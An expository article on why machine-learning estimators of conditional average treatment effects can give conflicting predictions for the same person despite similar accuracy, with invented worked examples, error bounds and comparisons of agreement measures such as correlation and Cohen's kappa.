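# Disagreement among estimators of heterogeneous treatment effects

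## What these estimators estimate and what their accuracy means

Heterogeneous treatment effects are differences in how much a treatment helps or harms different kinds of people. The treatment may be a drug, a school exercise, an advertisement or a phone call urging someone to vote. Researchers in medicine, economics, political science and marketing estimate these effects from records of people who did and did not receive the treatment. Over the past fifteen years or so, they have increasingly used machine learning. In this field, an estimator is a procedure that uses these records to predict the effect on any person from that person's measured characteristics. The practical aim is to treat only the people who would benefit.

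Two estimators can predict opposite treatment effects for the same person. In an invented example, a 74-year-old man is in hospital with a suspected stroke. One estimator predicts that aspirin would lower his risk of death or dependency at six months by three percentage points, and another predicts that it would raise the risk by two. An analyst fitted both to the same trial records, and they predict new patients' outcomes about equally well. A doctor would prescribe or withhold aspirin depending on which estimator they followed.

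Something similar happens with less artificial data. Künzel, Walter and Sekhon (2018), in *Causaltoolbox*, ran 28 estimators on a data set of about 10,000 American students, a third of whom had completed online exercises meant to foster a "learning mindset". Workshop organisers had built the data set from a real school trial. Four methods all estimated the average effect on achievement at 0.25 or 0.26. But among ten individual students, the 28 estimates were close together for five and markedly different for the other five, and a reasonable analyst could have picked any of the 28 estimators.

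### Potential outcomes and their averages

The standard framework gives every person two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The individual treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. The table below lists eight invented patients on a recovery scale where higher is better, and it includes the outcomes that did not happen, which no hospital could know.

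| Patient | Age | Y(1), with drug | Y(0), without drug | Individual effect | Received | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 70 | 62 | 50 | +12 | drug | 62 |
| B | under 70 | 48 | 58 | −10 | nothing | 58 |
| C | under 70 | 70 | 62 | +8 | nothing | 62 |
| D | under 70 | 52 | 58 | −6 | drug | 52 |
| E | 70 or over | 45 | 38 | +7 | drug | 45 |
| F | 70 or over | 41 | 37 | +4 | nothing | 37 |
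| G | 70 or over | 50 | 41 | +9 | drug | 50 |
| H | 70 or over | 36 | 36 | 0 | nothing | 36 |

The hospital's file contains the age column and the last two. It never contains the individual effect, because that takes both potential outcomes.

Averages are easier to get at. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of the individual effects over the whole population, here +3. A group average effect is the same mean over a chosen subgroup, such as +5 for the older patients. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the mean among people who share the measured characteristics x:

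τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

In the table, x is only an age group, so the CATE and the group average effect are the same. If x contained twenty characteristics, the CATE would be the average effect for a very narrow type of person, and a group average effect would average over many such types.

The ATE estimated from the recorded outcomes alone is +4 (a mean of 52.25 with the drug and 48.25 without), close to the true +3. For the under-70s, the estimate is −3 (57 with the drug and 60 without), but the true effect is +1. Eight patients is very few, but large data sets have the same problem when x is so detailed that few people share the same value.

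Even a perfectly estimated CATE is a poor guide to one person if people of the same type respond differently. The under-70s have a CATE of +1, but their individual effects range from −10 to +12. More data would not reveal these individual effects. Suppose half of the untreated patients of some type recover, and so do half of the treated ones. The drug might do nothing, or it might rescue every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm every patient who would otherwise have recovered. The data would be the same in both cases. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) states the general result that data cannot identify individual effects without strong extra assumptions.

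The expected squared error in predicting a person's own treatment effect is the sum of the variance of individual effects among people with the same x and the squared error of the CATE estimate. An estimator can reduce only the second term. The best CATE estimate is therefore also the best available prediction of the individual effect, though it may be a poor one.

*On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)* (Vegetabile, 2021) gives an example in which the CATE is the same for everyone but individual effects vary widely. Each person's effect is 1 + x + z, where researchers record x but not z. The standard deviation is 1 for x and 3 for z, and their correlation is −1/3, so at each value of x, the average z exactly cancels it. The CATE given x is therefore 1 for everybody, but individual effects have a standard deviation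 of about 2.8, and a little over a third of the population has a negative effect.

The CATE also depends on which characteristics x includes. In another of Vegetabile's examples, a randomised experiment records two characteristics. The CATE is x₁² + 1 given only the first and 3 − x₂² given only the second. For a person who scores 2 on both, these equal +5 and −1. Both are correct averages over different sets of people, so the difference is not due to estimation error. Given both characteristics, the CATE is +2. According to *Statistical Learning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025), conditioning on more characteristics makes the average more specific, but it is still an average.

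The terms used in the literature obscure the difference between a conditional average treatment effect (CATE) and an individual's own effect. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) defines the "individualized treatment effect" as a difference in risk among patients with the same characteristics, which is a CATE. Other authors call the same quantity individual benefit or individual lift. A review, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026), warns that the CATE is not the actual difference between any one person's two outcomes.

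### When data identify the CATE

Records contain one outcome per person, so researchers need assumptions to get from them to τ(x). Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a treated person really is that person's Y(1), and likewise for Y(0). This fails if "the treatment" comes in several hidden versions, and it fails if one person's treatment changes another's outcome. No unmeasured confounding means that, among people with the same x, who gets treated has nothing to do with their potential outcomes. Overlap means that people of every type have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Statisticians write the chance of treatment as e(x), the propensity score, and overlap requires it to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions

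τ(x) = E[Y | treated, X = x] − E[Y | untreated, X = x]

and both terms on the right are ordinary averages of recorded outcomes.

Confounding can make a treatment appear to have an effect that it doesn't have. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) uses an American experiment on get-out-the-vote calls with about 1.9 million people, of whom 59,264 were assigned to be called. The chance of being assigned a call varied between kinds of voter. A plain comparison gives an effect on turnout of 4 percentage points, but after accounting for the varying chances, any effect must be smaller than 1 point. This correction was possible because the researchers had recorded the relevant characteristics. When Vegetabile let the unrecorded z influence who got treated, the mean squared error of the CATE estimate rose from about 0.02 to 5.7, even though the fitted model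 had the correct form.

A randomised trial removes this problem because chance assigns the treatment. There is no confounding, recorded or unrecorded, and every type of person has a known probability of treatment. The trial therefore identifies the CATE for any choice of x, but it does not reveal individual effects and may have too few patients to estimate a detailed CATE well. Chen and colleagues fitted 17 methods to two large trials of aspirin after stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. In one typical case, patients whom the model expected aspirin to harm did fare worse on aspirin in the training data, but not in the test data. None of the 17 methods reliably made predictions that held up in test data. Aspirin's effect may vary little between these patients, in which case the methods were mostly fitting noise.

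### The estimators

Most estimators first fit nuisance models, which are models of the outcome or the propensity score that are needed only to estimate the effect. The estimators differ mainly in what they smooth (average over similar people) and what they shrink (pull toward a simple default, such as zero, to reduce noise). The first five below are metalearners, which can use any prediction method as their "base learner".

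The S-learner fits a single model of the outcome, with treatment as one more input alongside x. To estimate a person's effect, the analyst sets the treatment input to 1, then to 0, and subtracts the predictions. Because the smoothing applies to the outcome as a whole, a base learner that drops weak inputs may drop the treatment too, which tends to shrink the estimated effect toward zero. This shrinkage helps when most true effects are zero and hurts otherwise. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) still lists it as the S-learner's main limitation.

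The T-learner fits two outcome models, μ̂₁(x) on treated people and μ̂₀(x) on untreated people, and estimates the effect as their difference, τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x). It smooths and shrinks each model separately but doesn't shrink the difference, so the estimated effect can be far more complicated than the true effect.

The X-learner starts from the same two models, μ̂₀ and μ̂₁. It imputes an effect for each treated person as the actual outcome minus μ̂₀(x), and for each untreated person as μ̂₁(x) minus the actual outcome. Regressing these imputed effects on x separately in each arm gives two estimates, τ̂₁ from the treated and τ̂₀ from the untreated. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two, usually ê(x)·τ̂₀(x) + (1 − ê(x))·τ̂₁(x). If few people got the treatment, ê(x) is small and most of the weight goes to τ̂₁, which relies on the well-estimated model of untreated people. Because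 the last regressions fit effects directly, the analyst can choose a simple form for the effects even when outcomes are complicated.

The R-learner, from Nie and Wager, fits m̂(x), the expected outcome regardless of treatment, and ê(x). It then looks for the function τ that minimises the average of

[(Y − m̂(x)) − (W − ê(x))·τ(x)]²

plus a penalty on the complexity of τ, where W is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest. The logic is easiest to follow for a type of person with an even chance of treatment. The average outcome m̂(x) then sits halfway between the two arms, so a treated person should exceed it by half the effect and an untreated person should fall short by half. The penalty shrinks the effect function itself. The predictions m̂ and ê for each person come from models fitted without that person's record.

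*Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) studies the DR-learner ("doubly robust"). The analyst fits ê, μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ on one part of the data, then uses them to give each person in another part a score, called the pseudo-outcome. The score is the T-learner's prediction plus a correction. The correction is the gap between the actual and predicted outcome, divided by the probability of the treatment the person received, with a minus sign for untreated people. Regressing the scores on x estimates the CATE. If the T-learner predicts a gain of 2 for a treated person who had a 0.25 chance of treatment, and the person's outcome was 3 better than predicted, the score is 2 + 3/0.25 = 14. Individual scores can be this far from the predicted effect, so the final regression has to smooth them. The advantage, as *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment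 Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) explains, is that the estimate is unbiased if either the propensity model or the outcome models are right.

A causal forest estimates treatment effects without fitting outcome models. In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2017) grow many decision trees, each on a random subsample. A tree divides people into small groups, or leaves, and the estimate in a leaf is the mean outcome of its treated members minus that of its untreated members. One subsample decides where a tree splits and a different one supplies the leaf estimates, which they call honesty. The forest averages the trees' estimates, which smooths the effect itself over people who tend to share leaves.

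Bayesian tree methods predict with a sum of many small trees, constrained by a prior, a probability distribution over models chosen before looking at the data. In BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), the usual prior gives a tree a 95% chance of splitting at all, each node one level down about a 24% chance, and each node at the next level about 11%. It also pulls leaf values toward zero. Early applications included the treatment as an ordinary input, as an S-learner does. In *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017) argue that this shrinks the effect indirectly, in a way that is hard to control. Their Bayesian causal forest models the outcome as μ(x, ê(x)) + τ(x)·W, with separate trees and a separate prior for the effect τ. This prior shrinks the estimates toward the same effect for everyone.

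No method is best in every setting. In the simulations in Künzel and colleagues' metalearner paper, the S-, T- and X-learners each performed best in some setting.

### Outcome error, effect error and proxy losses

Outcome error is the distance between a model's predictions and the outcomes observed in held-out data, usually as a root mean square. Anyone with real data can compute it, but it requires an outcome prediction. The S- and T-learners produce one, but the X-, R- and DR-learners and the causal forest do not, so some studies use predictions from their nuisance models instead.

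Low outcome error does not ensure a good effect estimate. Suppose a patient's expected recovery is 60 with the drug and 58 without it, an effect of +2. One model predicts 58.5 and 59.5, so it misses each outcome by 1.5 and estimates the effect as −1. A less accurate model predicts 65 and 63, so it misses each outcome by 5 but gets the effect right. *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) shows algebraically that errors in opposite directions add up when one prediction is subtracted from the other, while equal errors cancel.

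Effect error is the distance that matters for the patient, the root mean squared difference between τ̂(x) and τ(x):

√( (1/n) Σ (τ̂(xᵢ) − τ(xᵢ))² )

Papers report the root mean squared error of the estimated effects as PEHE (precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects), or as √PEHE where PEHE refers to the square. *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects* (Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2018) calls this error infeasible to compute on real data, since the true effect τ(x) is missing for every person in the validation set. Researchers therefore compute it on data for which they have set the true effects themselves. A typical "semi-simulated" benchmark keeps the characteristics of real people and generates both potential outcomes from a formula. The widely used IHDP benchmark does this for 747 records in 100 versions. Nie and Wager took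 the voting data, where the true effect was about zero, and added a known effect by flipping some of the recorded votes.

A proxy loss is a score that can be computed from real data and stands in for the error in an estimated treatment effect. *Causal Machine Learning for Surgical Interventions* (2025), for example, uses the difference in outcomes between each patient's nearest treated and untreated neighbours as a substitute for the true effect. This substitute is itself an estimate and has errors. Curth and van der Schaar also found that some proxies favour estimators built the same way as the proxy.

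What "comparably accurate" means depends on the kind of paper. In papers that propose new methods, it usually refers to effect error on semi-simulated benchmarks, according to Panagopoulos (2026) in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*. Applied papers on real patients or customers cannot measure effect error, so they use outcome error, a proxy loss, or a measure of how well the estimator ranks people for treatment. Chen and colleagues report that medical researchers have traditionally relied on outcome prediction and plots of the distribution of estimated effects.

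Which estimator is most accurate can depend on whether accuracy is measured by outcome error or effect error. Panagopoulos scored a common pool of estimators on three semi-simulated benchmarks. On ACIC2016, a T-learner had the lowest outcome error and an X-learner had the lowest effect error. On Twins, the best were an S-learner and an R-learner, respectively. On IHDP, a neural network called DragonNet was best on both measures.

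Estimators with nearly equal effect error can still predict different effects for the same person. *GeoACE* (2026) reports that its new estimator's effect error is only 0.13% above the best competitor's on one benchmark, and warns against reading the gap as evidence of equivalence. Effect error averages the size of the errors across people and ignores their direction. If a patient's true CATE is +1, an estimator that predicts +3 and one that predicts −1 are equally wrong.

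## Why estimators with equal accuracy can disagree

Two estimators that miss a patient's CATE by the same amount in opposite directions differ by twice that amount. Across a population, the effect errors of two estimators determine the smallest and largest disagreement they can have, and this range is usually wide.

### The range of possible disagreement

Let r₁ and r₂ be the effect errors of two estimators, τ̂₁ and τ̂₂. Their disagreement D is the root mean squared difference between their predictions, so D² = E[(τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²], where E is the average over the population. Subtracting the true effect τ from both predictions leaves the difference between them unchanged, so D² is also the average of [(τ̂₁ − τ) − (τ̂₂ − τ)]². Multiplying out the square gives

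D² = r₁² + r₂² − 2E[(τ̂₁ − τ)(τ̂₂ − τ)]

The last term contains the average product of the two errors. This product is positive when the estimators tend to be wrong in the same direction about the same people, which makes D smaller. It is negative when they tend to be wrong in opposite directions, which makes D larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it always lies between −r₁r₂ and r₁r₂. At those two extremes, the right-hand side becomes (r₁ + r₂)² and (r₁ − r₂)², so

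|r₁ − r₂| ≤ D ≤ r₁ + r₂

Two estimators with the same root-mean-square error r can agree perfectly or differ by as much as 2r, depending on how similar their errors are. If ρ is the average product of their errors divided by r², the root-mean-square difference between their estimates is D = r√(2(1 − ρ)).

| ρ | Errors | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | identical | 0 |
| 0.9 | very similar | 0.45r |
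| 0.5 | partly shared | r |
| 0 | unrelated | 1.41r |
| −1 | exactly opposite | 2r |

Even at ρ = 0.5, the estimators are as far from each other as each is from the truth. Readers can't determine ρ from a paper that reports only effect errors. For example, the errors of *GeoACE* and its best competitor differ by 0.13%. If the competitor's error were 1, the disagreement between the two could be anything from 0.0013 to 2.0013.

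Two estimators are certain to agree closely only when both have small errors. If both effect errors are at most 0.1, D is at most 0.2, whichever methods the analyst used. Nearly equal errors don't guarantee close agreement, and neither does a high rank on a benchmark.

Because D is at most r₁ + r₂, the larger of the two errors is at least D/2. Real data don't reveal r₁ or r₂, but an analyst can compute D from the two sets of predictions. If the estimators disagree by 3 points, at least one has an effect error of 1.5 points or more, though D doesn't show which. The same bound applies to predictions for one person. In the invented stroke example, one estimator predicted a benefit of 3 percentage points from aspirin and the other a harm of 2, so at least one was wrong about that type of patient by 2.5 points or more.

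Two estimators can disagree more about a subgroup than about the whole population. Suppose D is the root-mean-square difference between their predictions over the population, and r₁ and r₂ are their root-mean-square effect errors. If a subgroup makes up a share p of the population, the average squared difference inside it, multiplied by p, can't exceed D². The estimators' average predictions for the subgroup can therefore differ by up to D/√p, which is at most (r₁ + r₂)/√p. If both errors are 0.1 and the subgroup is 5% of the population, this limit is 0.2/√0.05, or about 0.89. The estimators reach it if they are exactly right about the other 95% of people and miss by about 0.45 in opposite directions inside the subgroup. For one person in 10,000, the limit is 20, so two estimators with small errors over a population can disagree by almost any amount about a particular individual.

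### An example with two groups

Suppose a population consists of two equal halves, A and B, and the treatment raises the outcome by 2 in both.

| | Effect in A | Effect in B | Average effect | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Estimator 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimator 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Estimator 1 is wrong by +2 in group A and −2 in group B, and estimator 2 is wrong by −2 and +2. The product of their errors is −4 in both groups, so D² = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 and D = 4, the largest value possible when both errors have size 2. Someone who used estimator 1 would conclude that only group A benefits, while estimator 2 would lead them to conclude that only group B does.

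Both estimators get the average effect exactly right, so checking them against a trial's average result would not reveal the errors in either. Something similar can happen in real analyses. *Assessing Treatment Effect Variation in Observational Studies* (2019) reports that teams in a data challenge estimated the average effect at between 0.25 and 0.27, against a true value of 0.24, but disagreed considerably about how the effect varied.

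### Why outcome error hides the difference

Mistakes of this kind barely affect outcome error because of how the expected outcome depends on τ. If m(x) is the expected outcome regardless of treatment and e is the probability of treatment, treated people of type x have an expected outcome of m + (1 − e)τ, and untreated people have m − eτ. With W equal to 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people, both are m + (W − e)τ. Nie and Wager build the R-learner on this decomposition, which Peter Robinson introduced in 1988.

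Now take an estimator that has m right and the effect wrong. It predicts m + (W − e)τ̂. For treated people, it misses the expected outcome by (1 − e) times its error in the effect, and for untreated people by e times that error. Squaring these misses and averaging them over the treated share e and the untreated share 1 − e gives a factor of e(1 − e)² + (1 − e)e², which simplifies to e(1 − e). So at each x,

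mean squared outcome error = noise variance + e(1 − e)(τ̂ − τ)²

Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2023), in *How to select predictive models for causal inference?*, prove the population-averaged version of this identity. The factor e(1 − e) is at most 1/4, so a squared error in the effect contributes at most a quarter of its size to the outcome error.

In the two-group example, suppose that half of each group gets the treatment and that outcomes vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 10, so the noise variance is 100. The true effects would score 100. Both estimators miss the effect by 2 everywhere, which adds ¼ × 2² = 1, so both score 101. If the average outcome is 60, the correct predictions for group A are 61 with treatment and 59 without it. Estimator 1 predicts 62 and 58, and estimator 2 predicts 60 and 60. Every prediction is off by 1, which is a tenth of the standard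 deviation.

A score of 101 is hard to tell from 100. With normally distributed noise and 1,000 held-out people, even a perfect model's score has a standard error of about 4.5. Scoring two models on the same people cancels most of that variation, but it still takes about 1,600 people before the expected gap between estimator 1 and the truth reaches two standard errors. The truth is not usually among the candidates. The expected gap between estimators 1 and 2 is zero, so a larger test set wouldn't help an analyst choose between them.

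The identity also shows that errors in the estimated effect add little to the outcome error when few people get the treatment. If e is 0.05, then e(1 − e) is 0.0475, and missing the effect by 2 adds only 0.19 to the outcome error. An estimator would have to miss the effect by about 4.6 to add 1.

Real models also get m wrong, which adds a third term, the squared error in m, at full weight. An estimator with the right effect but an error of 1.5 in m would score 102.25 in the example, worse than both wrong estimators. Doutreligne and Varoquaux simulated a similar case, in which a treatment reduced deaths among very ill patients, few of whom went untreated. A random forest predicted deaths better than a linear model did but estimated the effects worse. The linear model had the wrong shape, but it extrapolated better to very ill patients who went untreated. In the paper's larger experiments,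 plain outcome error was one of the worst of the scores compared for ranking estimators by effect error.

Outcome error bounds effect error, but the bound is useful only when overlap is good. If everyone's chance of being treated, and of going untreated, is at least η, the squared effect error is at most 2/η times the mean squared outcome error, minus twice the sum of the two arms' noise variances. With a mean squared outcome error of 101, a noise variance of 100 in each arm and η = 0.5, the bound is 404 − 400 = 4, which is exactly the squared effect error of estimators 1 and 2. With η = 0.05, the bound is 3,640, which allows an effect error of about 60 where the true effect is 2. Doutreligne and Varoquaux call the bound "very loose" when overlap is weak.

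### Causes in the way estimators work

Any two estimators could in principle behave like the invented pair above. Their errors differ for several reasons, and most analyses involve more than one.

One cause is that estimators shrink toward different values. Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues examine the extreme case in *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025). If the penalty on variation in the effect is so heavy that everyone gets the same estimate, the DR-learner's estimate approaches the average treatment effect. The R-learner's approaches an average that weights each person by e(1 − e), where e is their probability of treatment. Suppose half the population has an effect of 4 and an even chance of treatment, and the other half has no effect and a 5% chance of treatment. The DR-learner would estimate an effect of 2 for everyone and the R-learner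 about 3.4, even with unlimited data. Lighter penalties pull the estimates part of the way toward these two numbers.

Shrinking the two arms separately can make the estimated effect vary with a characteristic when the true effect does not. Nie and Wager consider the lasso, a linear regression that pulls coefficients toward zero, fitted once to treated people and once to untreated people. Suppose one characteristic has a true coefficient of 1 in both arms, so the effect doesn't depend on it. The treated group is small and its fit needs a strong penalty, which cuts the coefficient to 0.4. In the larger untreated group, the coefficient falls only to 0.9. The T-learner subtracts the untreated coefficient from the treated one, gets −0.5, and predicts harm for everyone with a high value of that characteristic. An estimator that shrinks the effect directly would tend to predict no difference. Curth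 and van der Schaar (2021), in *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation*, point out that some common strategies implicitly encourage differences in the effect where none exist.

Hahn and colleagues describe a further problem they call "regularization-induced confounding". Suppose a drug does nothing, illness lowers recovery by 10 points, and 80% of treated patients but only 20% of untreated ones are ill. If a model shrinks the estimated effect of illness from −10 to −7, it leaves 3 points unexplained for every ill patient. Treated patients are ill more often, so the model attributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points of harm to the drug. Hahn and colleagues find that adding the estimated propensity score to the model's inputs reduces this bias, and recommend doing so routinely. Two analysts with the same data can therefore estimate different effects if only one of them follows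 this advice.

Every default suits some data sets better than others. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* argues that the IHDP and ACIC2016 benchmarks, for example, have characteristics that favour some algorithms over others.

A second cause is the noise from subtracting one fitted model from another. If two models each predict outcomes of around 60 with an independent error of 1.5, each is accurate to 2.5%, but the error in their difference is about 2.1, which is larger than a treatment effect of 2. Estimators that subtract fitted models keep this noise in their effect estimates, while those that smooth the effect itself remove some of it.

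Künzel and colleagues illustrate how estimators can disagree with an example that has ten treated people, many untreated people and a constant true effect of 1. A careful analyst would fit a straight line to the few treated people and a more detailed curve, with jumps at two points, to the plentiful untreated data. The T-learner's estimated effect then has jumps at the same two points. The X-learner can avoid these jumps because its final step can fit a simple function to the imputed effects. The methods give similar estimates when the noise is small. In a trial of a mailing that encouraged people to vote, with 38,218 treated and 191,243 untreated voters and only seven characteristics, the S-learner's and T-learner's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 when both used random forests.

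Weak overlap makes this noise worse. Among 1,000 people of one type, a 50% chance of treatment gives about 500 treated people. With an outcome standard deviation of 10, their average has a standard error of 0.45. A 2% chance gives about 20 treated people and a standard error of 2.2. A useful estimate for such a type has to borrow information from other types, and each method borrows differently. The T-learner extrapolates from whichever treated people it has, the DR-learner divides outcome errors by 0.02, which multiplies them by 50, and the R-learner gives the whole group very little weight. Outcome error is also least informative for these people, since e(1 − e) is about 0.02.

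Künzel and colleagues suggest that weak overlap may explain why the 28 estimates diverged for some students. But they estimated every student's chance of treatment to be between 0.15 and 0.46, which makes this explanation doubtful. Sparse data for particular combinations of characteristics could produce the same pattern without weak overlap. Randomisation removes weak overlap, but the estimates from the two randomised aspirin trials were still unreliable.

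Errors in the nuisance models are another cause of disagreement, because estimators use these models in different ways. Suppose the true effect for some type of person is 2, and the model of untreated outcomes is correct but the model of treated outcomes predicts 3 points too low. The T-learner subtracts the untreated prediction from the treated prediction and gets −1. The DR-learner adds a correction based on the treated model's errors, which it divides by the estimated chance of treatment. If the true chance is 0.2 but the propensity model gives 0.1, the correction averages 6 points instead of 3. The DR-learner's estimate is therefore 5 on average, which is 3 too high, while the T-learner's is 3 too low.

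Nuisance errors also make a person's predicted effect depend on the arm they were assigned to. The X-learner, for example, imputes treated people's effects with the untreated model and untreated people's effects with the treated model. If only the untreated model is wrong, only treated people get distorted targets. In *Consistent Labeling Across Group Assignments*, Fu, Liao and Lin (2025) measured this dependence on synthetic data. They trained each estimator 30 times on the same people, randomly reassigning treatment each time, and tested whether each person's predicted effect differed between the runs in which that person was treated and the runs in which they weren't. The share of people with a significant difference fell as the data grew, but remained substantial for many estimators at a million people. The share also rose with model complexity.

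These errors can be large. In *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, Yu and Sun (2024) ran 16 models on 43,200 samples drawn from 12 data sets with real outcomes. In 62% of cases, the estimate had a larger mean squared error than predicting zero effect for everyone. Such an estimator has an effect error larger than the root mean square of the effect itself. By the bound on D, two such estimators can differ by more than twice that amount, so their estimates can have opposite signs.

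### Causes in the analyst's choices

Tuning means choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty or the depth of a tree. Doutreligne and Varoquaux compared outcome models on 77 simulations with a known average effect. Random forests did well in most of them, but performed worst when their trees were limited to a depth of 2. Where treated and untreated people differed markedly, a simple linear model did better than the forests.

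Analysts usually tune on observed outcomes because they have no better option, but this can lead them to choose a model that estimates effects poorly. *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) gives an example with three candidate models. The one with the lowest error on observed outcomes generalised poorly in the treated arm and had a high effect error.

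Analysts who tune on different scores can end up with different estimators, even when the scores are of the same kind. On ACIC2016, Panagopoulos also used three scores that measure how well a model ranks people for treatment. The T-learner did best on one, the R-learner on another and the DR-learner on the third, although all three used the same tree-based prediction method, XGBoost, as their base learner.

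The choice of base learner matters in a similar way. In the simulations in Künzel and colleagues' metalearner paper, Bayesian trees did better when outcomes followed a linear pattern or data were scarce, while random forests seemed to do better with large data sets or purely local patterns. Analysts can choose a base learner accordingly if they know which of these conditions applies, but often they don't know.

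The choice of characteristics is a different sort of cause because it changes the quantity being estimated. Künzel and colleagues produced their 28 estimates of the learning-mindset effect by running 14 procedures with and without a variable that identified the student's school. They ran both versions because including the variable makes it impossible to separate out the influence of the school's other recorded features, while omitting it discards information.

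The bounds on D assume that both estimators have the same target τ, but estimators with different inputs have different targets. In Vegetabile's example, a person's CATE is +5 given one characteristic and −1 given another, and both values are correct. The rule that at least one estimator must be wrong by at least half the disagreement applies only once the analyst chooses one target. If that target is the CATE given both characteristics, which is +2, each value is off by 3.

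Two runs with the same method, settings and characteristics can still differ because of the random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, distinguish two sources of this variation. The learning algorithm may be random, as when a neural network starts from random weights. The analyst may also split the data at random when fitting the nuisance models.

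In one experiment, a small neural network was trained on the same simulated data set of 100 people with 1,000 different random seeds, then used to predict the probability of an outcome for one new person. In about 75% of pairs of seeds, the predictions were more than 0.1 apart. An average treatment effect was also estimated by averaging scores like those of the DR-learner, with random forests as nuisance models and the data split in two. About 90% of pairs of seeds gave estimates more than 0.01 apart, and averaging the results of 80 seeds barely helped. Bagging, which means fitting the model to many random subsamples and averaging the predictions, did help. With 320 subsamples, no pair of seeds gave neural network predictions more than 0.1 apart.

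A hundred people is a small sample, and seeds can matter less in other settings. *To Adopt or Not to Adopt* (2026), a study of the euro's effect on trade, refitted a causal forest with 20 seeds, and the average effect stayed between 0.193 and 0.221. The individual effects may still have varied more than the average did, since estimators 1 and 2 disagreed about individuals despite having the same average.

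Changing only the random seed can't usually produce the largest disagreements. Two refits of one estimator on the same data vary around the same mean prediction, so the product of their errors, averaged over many pairs of seeds, is never negative. By the formula for D², two refits therefore typically disagree by at most about 1.41r, while two different methods can disagree by as much as 2r.

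## How disagreement is measured and how large it is

The root mean squared difference D is one way to measure disagreement. Recent studies on real data report the correlation between two estimators' predictions, or how often the two lead to the same treatment recommendation. The same pair of estimators can appear to agree on one of these measures and disagree on another.

### Seven measures on one table

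In a hypothetical trial, two analysts fit different estimators, P and Q, to the same records and predict the effect of a drug on ten new patients. Effects are in points on a recovery scale where higher is better. Each analyst recommends the drug to every patient whose predicted effect is positive.

| Person | P | Q | P − Q | P recommends | Q recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 | drug | drug |
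| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | drug | drug |
| 3 | 8 | 13 | −5 | drug | drug |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 5 | drug | nothing |
| 5 | 3 | −3 | 6 | drug | nothing |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | 4 | drug | nothing |
| 7 | 1 | −4 | 5 | drug | nothing |
| 8 | −3 | −5 | 2 | nothing | nothing |
| 9 | −6 | −8 | 2 | nothing | nothing |
| 10 | −10 | −11 | 1 | nothing | nothing |

The correlations between P and Q are above 0.9, yet four of the ten patients get opposite recommendations.

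| Measure | Value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared difference (D) | 3.7 points | whether the gaps change any decision |
| Pearson correlation | 0.93 | differences in average and in spread |
| Spearman correlation | 0.95 | the size of every effect |
| Opposite signs | 40% | whether the conflict is between +1 and −1 or +10 and −10 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | whether the rules rank people differently or only draw the line elsewhere |
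| Overlap of the top 20% | 1 person of 2 | everyone outside the top group |
| Share differing by more than 3 points | 50% | how far beyond 3 points the gaps go |

The squared differences add up to 136, so D is √13.6, or about 3.7. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two columns follow a straight line. It multiplies each person's distance from P's average by their distance from Q's average, adds up the products, and scales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. Here that gives 481/√(424 × 634), or 0.93. Adding 10 to all of Q's predictions, or doubling them, would leave this number unchanged. The two measures are connected by

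D² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2·s_P·s_Q·(1 − r)

where s_P and s_Q are the standard deviations of the two columns and r is their correlation. In the table, the three terms are 4.0, 2.1 and 7.5. A correlation contains no information about the first two.

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Q reorders a few neighbours (person 3 moves from third place to first), so the Spearman correlation is 0.95. This measure suits decisions that depend only on order, such as choosing patients for a clinic with a fixed number of places.

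Cohen's kappa compares how often two rules agree with how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. P and Q agree on six of the ten people, a rate of 0.6. P treats 70% of people and Q treats 30%, so two unrelated rules with those shares would both treat 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of people and both leave 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 untreated. Chance agreement is therefore 0.42, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42) = 0.31.

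Kappa cannot exceed 0.31 for rules with these shares, because a rule that treats seven people and a rule that treats three must disagree about at least four. If the drug had side effects and both analysts required a predicted gain of at least 5 points, P and Q would treat the same three people and kappa would be 1, even though the predictions had not changed.

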